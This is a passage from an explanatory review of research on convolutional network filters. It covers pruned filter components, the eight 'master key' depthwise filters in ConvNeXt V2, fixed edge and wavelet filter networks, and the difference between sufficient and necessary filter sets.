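They started with ResNet-50 and VGG16 networks already trained on ImageNet and removed the other six components from every 3 × 3 filter. Accuracy fell sharply at first. After they trained the remaining components for eight more passes through the images, ResNet-50 reached 94% of its original accuracy and VGG16 reached 92%. A network that started at 75% accuracy and kept 94% of it would end at 70.5%.

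Two of the three components are slopes, and these are steerable, so training can mix them to make a plain edge filter at any angle. The 10° filter in the section on surveys, for example, is an exact mixture of the two. The experiment therefore restricts the shape of the filters but not their angles. It shows that a network can do without most of the finer structure in its filters, but it does not test how many angles the network needs.

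Frija-Altarac and Toews also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, keeping different numbers of components. The second column of the table follows from the component patterns. The six lowest components include the three second-order ones, which together make simple line filters at any angle.

| Components | Filters the network can make | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
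| 1 | averages only | 32.5% | 43.0% |
| 3 | averages and slopes at any angle | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| 6 | also simple line filters at any angle | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| 9 | any 3 × 3 filter | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With averages only, no 3 × 3 filter in VGG16 was selective for orientation, yet the network still classified about a third of the images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Adding the two slopes doubled its accuracy. The other six components together added only another 6.4 percentage points, but leaving them out still raised the error rate by almost a quarter, from 27.0% to 33.4%.

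These results are only partly about first layers. In VGG16, the restriction applied to every layer, including the first, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the first layer. ResNet-50's first-layer filters are 7 × 7, so a restriction on 3 × 3 filters would not affect them.

### The clusters behind the master key filters

A line of work on depthwise filters goes further and replaces thousands of learned filters with eight. It began with a survey, *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than a million depthwise filters of each size, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, from networks trained on ImageNet. Babaiee and colleagues saw the same few patterns in depthwise layers at every depth, but little structure in ordinary convolutional filters beyond the early layers.

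To sort the filters, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Here the code was a single number between 0 and 1. They stepped through the possible codes, looked at the filter each one produced, and labelled ten patterns by hand: a round centre with a surround, a cross, a horizontal first derivative, a vertical first derivative and a second derivative along one axis, each in two versions with opposite signs. None of the labels is for a diagonal edge.

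They then matched every trained filter to its closest reconstruction and counted the filter as clustered if the match was good enough. By this test, 97% of the filters in one version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern depthwise network, were clustered, compared with 95% for the original ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% for HorNet and 57% for ConvMixer.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence that edge filters favor a few discrete angles than it may seem. For 7 × 7 filters, the test accepted any match with a cosine dissimilarity below 0.3. If this means one minus the cosine similarity, a match needs a similarity above 0.7. An ideal first-derivative filter at 45° has a similarity of cos 45° = 0.707 to both the horizontal and the vertical derivative, so it passes. Filters at all other angles are closer to one of the axes and pass more easily. The test could therefore count all of a layer's edge filters in the horizontal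 and vertical clusters even if they covered the circle evenly.

The stricter threshold for 5 × 5 filters, 0.2, would exclude ideal edge filters within about 8° of a diagonal but accept the other 82% of directions. The one-number code adds to the problem because it has to represent a filter's type, sign and angle together. An autoencoder limited to such a code will reproduce the common shapes and tend to drop rarer ones.

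### From thousands of filters to eight

Babaiee and colleagues later asked how few filters a network could use. As Lindeberg and colleagues describe the procedure, they took candidate filters from the autoencoder's one-number code and replaced every depthwise filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its best approximation of the form

a × candidate + b

where a and b are numbers chosen to minimise the error. A negative a swaps the bright and dark sides. They then removed candidates one at a time, always dropping the one that mattered least to accuracy. Accuracy held steady until eight were left, then began to fall. They called these eight the master key filters and proposed that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the images, the network or the depth of the layer.

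Six of the eight are edge filters. Two of these are centred, one for each axis. The other four are smaller and lie about half a grid step off centre, one towards each side of the grid. The last two have no orientation. One is a round blob, and the other sharpens the image by exaggerating the difference between a position and its surroundings.

Lindeberg and colleagues measured how closely the edge filters follow the axes. They treated the absolute weights of each filter as a cloud of points and calculated its spread along x, its spread along y and the covariance between the two. An ideal first-derivative filter spreads furthest in the direction in which brightness changes, so these numbers give its angle:

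angle of greatest spread = ½ atan2(2 × covariance, x spread − y spread)

One centred filter has spreads of 3.847 and 1.848 and a covariance of −0.011, so it is 0.3° from the horizontal axis. The other centred filter has spreads of 1.634 and 3.347 and a covariance of −0.080, so it is 2.7° from the vertical axis. For comparison, turning the first filter by 45° would raise its covariance to about 1. The orientations of the four small filters are harder to measure this way because their clouds are nearly round, but their centres are displaced in directions within 10° of an axis.

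These eight filters therefore really are closely aligned, but it is less certain that the thousands of filters they replaced were too. Every candidate came from the one-number code, so the search could select a diagonal edge filter only if the code could produce one. The search also scored a set of candidates by the network's accuracy, so a diagonal filter that is rare or easy to approximate would be among the first removed.

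### How well eight filters work

Lindeberg and colleagues modelled each of the eight filters with a simple formula, mostly a difference between neighbouring pixels combined with Gaussian smoothing. They compared the learned and idealised versions in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet. The results for the retrained networks are averages of three runs.

| Depthwise filters | Other weights retrained? | Accuracy |
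|---|---|---|
| Learned freely | yes | 82.79% |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | yes | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | yes | 82.54% |
| Eight idealised filters with learned amounts of smoothing | yes | 82.61% |
| Eight idealised filters, best version | no | 65.70% |

Using the eight master key filters lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, which is roughly the variation between runs of the ordinary network. The idealised filters lowered it by 0.25 points, a small loss but larger than that variation. Letting the network adjust the smoothing recovered little of this loss, so the filters' general shapes seem to matter more than their exact sizes.

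Two details of the experiment make the restriction milder than it sounds. First, Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight filters each channel would use based on a fully trained network. The restricted network therefore started with a good arrangement of filters, even though it did not learn the filters itself. Second, its other weights started from those of a network trained on unlabeled images with no restriction on its filters. A harder test would assign the eight filters to channels at random and start from random weights.

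Second, the depthwise filters hold only about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights (6,624 filters with 49 weights each), so freezing them leaves almost 99% of the weights trainable.

The round blob accounts for 4,176 of the 6,624 filters and the sharpening filter for 915. The remaining 1,533, fewer than a quarter, are edge filters, of which 1,080 respond to horizontal edges and 453 to vertical ones. Diagonal edges have no category, so the counts cannot show how many of the original filters were closer to a diagonal than to an axis.

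### Other directions from the same eight filters

Photographs contain edges at every angle. Lindeberg and colleagues argue that a network with only horizontal and vertical edge filters could represent them through the steering described earlier, which works with the two centred filters and, at a finer scale, with the four small ones.

The small off-centre filters can also make line filters. In one row, the two horizontal ones are approximately (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Half their sum and their difference are

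½ × [(0, −1, 1) + (−1, 1, 0)] = (−½, 0, ½)

(0, −1, 1) − (−1, 1, 0) = (1, −2, 1)

A pair of off-centre filters can serve as both a centred edge filter and a filter for dark lines, which may explain why training would place the filters off centre. This works only along the two axes, however, so Lindeberg and colleagues suggest adding the missing xy pattern as a ninth filter.

Each depthwise filter processes its own channel, so steering also depends on what the channels contain. If two channels contain the same map, and one has a horizontal edge filter and the other a vertical one, the weighted sum of their outputs equals the output of an edge filter at an intermediate angle. The sum is not equivalent to rotating either filter if the maps differ. Training can produce channels with similar maps, since the layers that mix channels are still trained, but the accuracy figures do not show whether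 this happens.

### Why the eight filters are not first-layer filters

None of the eight filters comes from a network's first layer. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny begins with an ordinary convolution that cuts the image into patches 4 pixels wide and turns each patch into 96 channels. Babaiee and colleagues left this kind of layer out of their survey because it learns Gabor-like filters, which were already familiar. The frozen-filter experiments also let this layer train. A network that seems to work with edge filters at only two orientations, horizontal and vertical, may therefore have filters at many other angles in its first layer.

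Most of the depthwise filters are also far from the pixels. The network has four stages, and the number of channels doubles from each to the next:

| Stage | Depthwise layers | Channels | Filters | Image pixels per grid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 96 | 288 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 192 | 576 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 384 | 3,456 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 768 | 2,304 | 32 |

The first stage contains 4% of the filters, while the last two contain 87%. For an image 224 pixels wide, the maps in the last stage are 7 × 7, the same size as the filters. A filter in that stage compares large regions of the image, and its "horizontal edge" is a difference between the upper and lower parts of an abstract map rather than a line in the photograph. An axis preference in such layers could have different causes from one in a layer that works on pixels.

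### The same fixed filters in every layer

The most restrictive experiments fix all the spatial filters in a network and train only the weights that combine their outputs. In *Enhancing Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks through Regularization with Edge and Line Features*, Linse, Brückner and Martinetz (2024) built networks from a fixed set of 3 × 3 edge and line filters. The filter outputs pass through a ReLU, and a learned 1 × 1 convolution then combines them. On four datasets of closely related classes with few training images, these networks were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate than networks with the same number of learned weights.

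They also varied the number of filters and the number of dimensions the filters spanned. The number of dimensions had little effect, but sets of nine or more filters worked best. This fits the earlier point that, with a ReLU, the opposite of an existing filter adds information without adding a dimension.

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) used a network of 11 layers with nine fixed filters in each. Eight are Morlet wavelets, which closely resemble Gabor functions, at eight orientations and a single scale. The ninth is a blur filter. Every layer applies all nine filters to every channel, so the first layer turns the three colour channels into 27. The only weights learned in these layers are those of the 1 × 1 convolutions that mix the channels.

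The network combines the outputs of each wavelet's even and odd parts, much as the energy model of complex cells does, so the wavelets distinguish eight orientations but don't show direction, meaning which side of an edge is brighter. The network passes on the blur's output unchanged, and comparing that output at neighbouring positions still shows which side is brighter.

Eight orientations were enough for the network to learn at about the same rate as ResNet-50. As with the random first layer, the evidence is a pair of learning curves, with no table of final accuracies.

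Passi and colleagues then froze the mixing weights too, in up to five of the early layers, and trained the rest of the network to classify miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. When the frozen weights came from principal component analysis of each layer's outputs on 10,000 images, without using labels, freezing five layers had only a minor effect on accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the frozen weights were random.

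This result is compatible with the success of a random first layer in Chowers and Weiss, because one random layer is easier to compensate for than five, and the random layers in the two studies change the number of channels differently. In the VGG networks, the random layer turns 27 values into 64, so it can preserve them all. In the wavelet network, the third layer's filters produce 64 × 9 = 576 channels, which the mixing step reduces to 64. A random mixture keeps an arbitrary ninth of the dimensions, whereas principal component analysis keeps the ones that vary most across images. A random layer therefore seems to do little harm when it expands its input, but much more when it compresses it.

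### Sufficient filters and necessary filters

A set of filters is sufficient if a network can reach high accuracy with it, and necessary if the network cannot do so without it. Every experiment that retrained the other layers tested whether the filters were sufficient. The results do not show that training would produce the same filters, because many different sets can be sufficient.

A network can perform well with fixed filters that do not resemble the ones it would learn. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a network with a random first layer reached high accuracy, although the energy profiles of trained first layers show that they are not random. Likewise, 82.5% accuracy with edge filters along two axes does not show that the learned filters lie only along those axes.

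When Lindeberg and colleagues put the eight idealised filters into a trained network and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points, because the network had relied on details of its original filters that the idealised ones lack. Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so those details were not necessary for the task. Frija-Altarac and Toews saw the same pattern when they removed six of the nine components.

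Neither drop in accuracy shows which details mattered. Replacing a filter with its nearest idealised version changes its angle, width and fine structure together, and small errors can build up over 18 depthwise layers. To test angles alone, someone could rotate each edge filter in a trained first layer to the nearest horizontal or vertical direction and leave everything else unchanged. The immediate loss of accuracy would show how much the network relied on the other angles. Because the later layers were trained with the original angles, any rotation might reduce accuracy, so a control would rotate the same filters by equally large amounts in random directions. Retraining the later layers with the rotated filters frozen would then show whether the lost angles were necessary.
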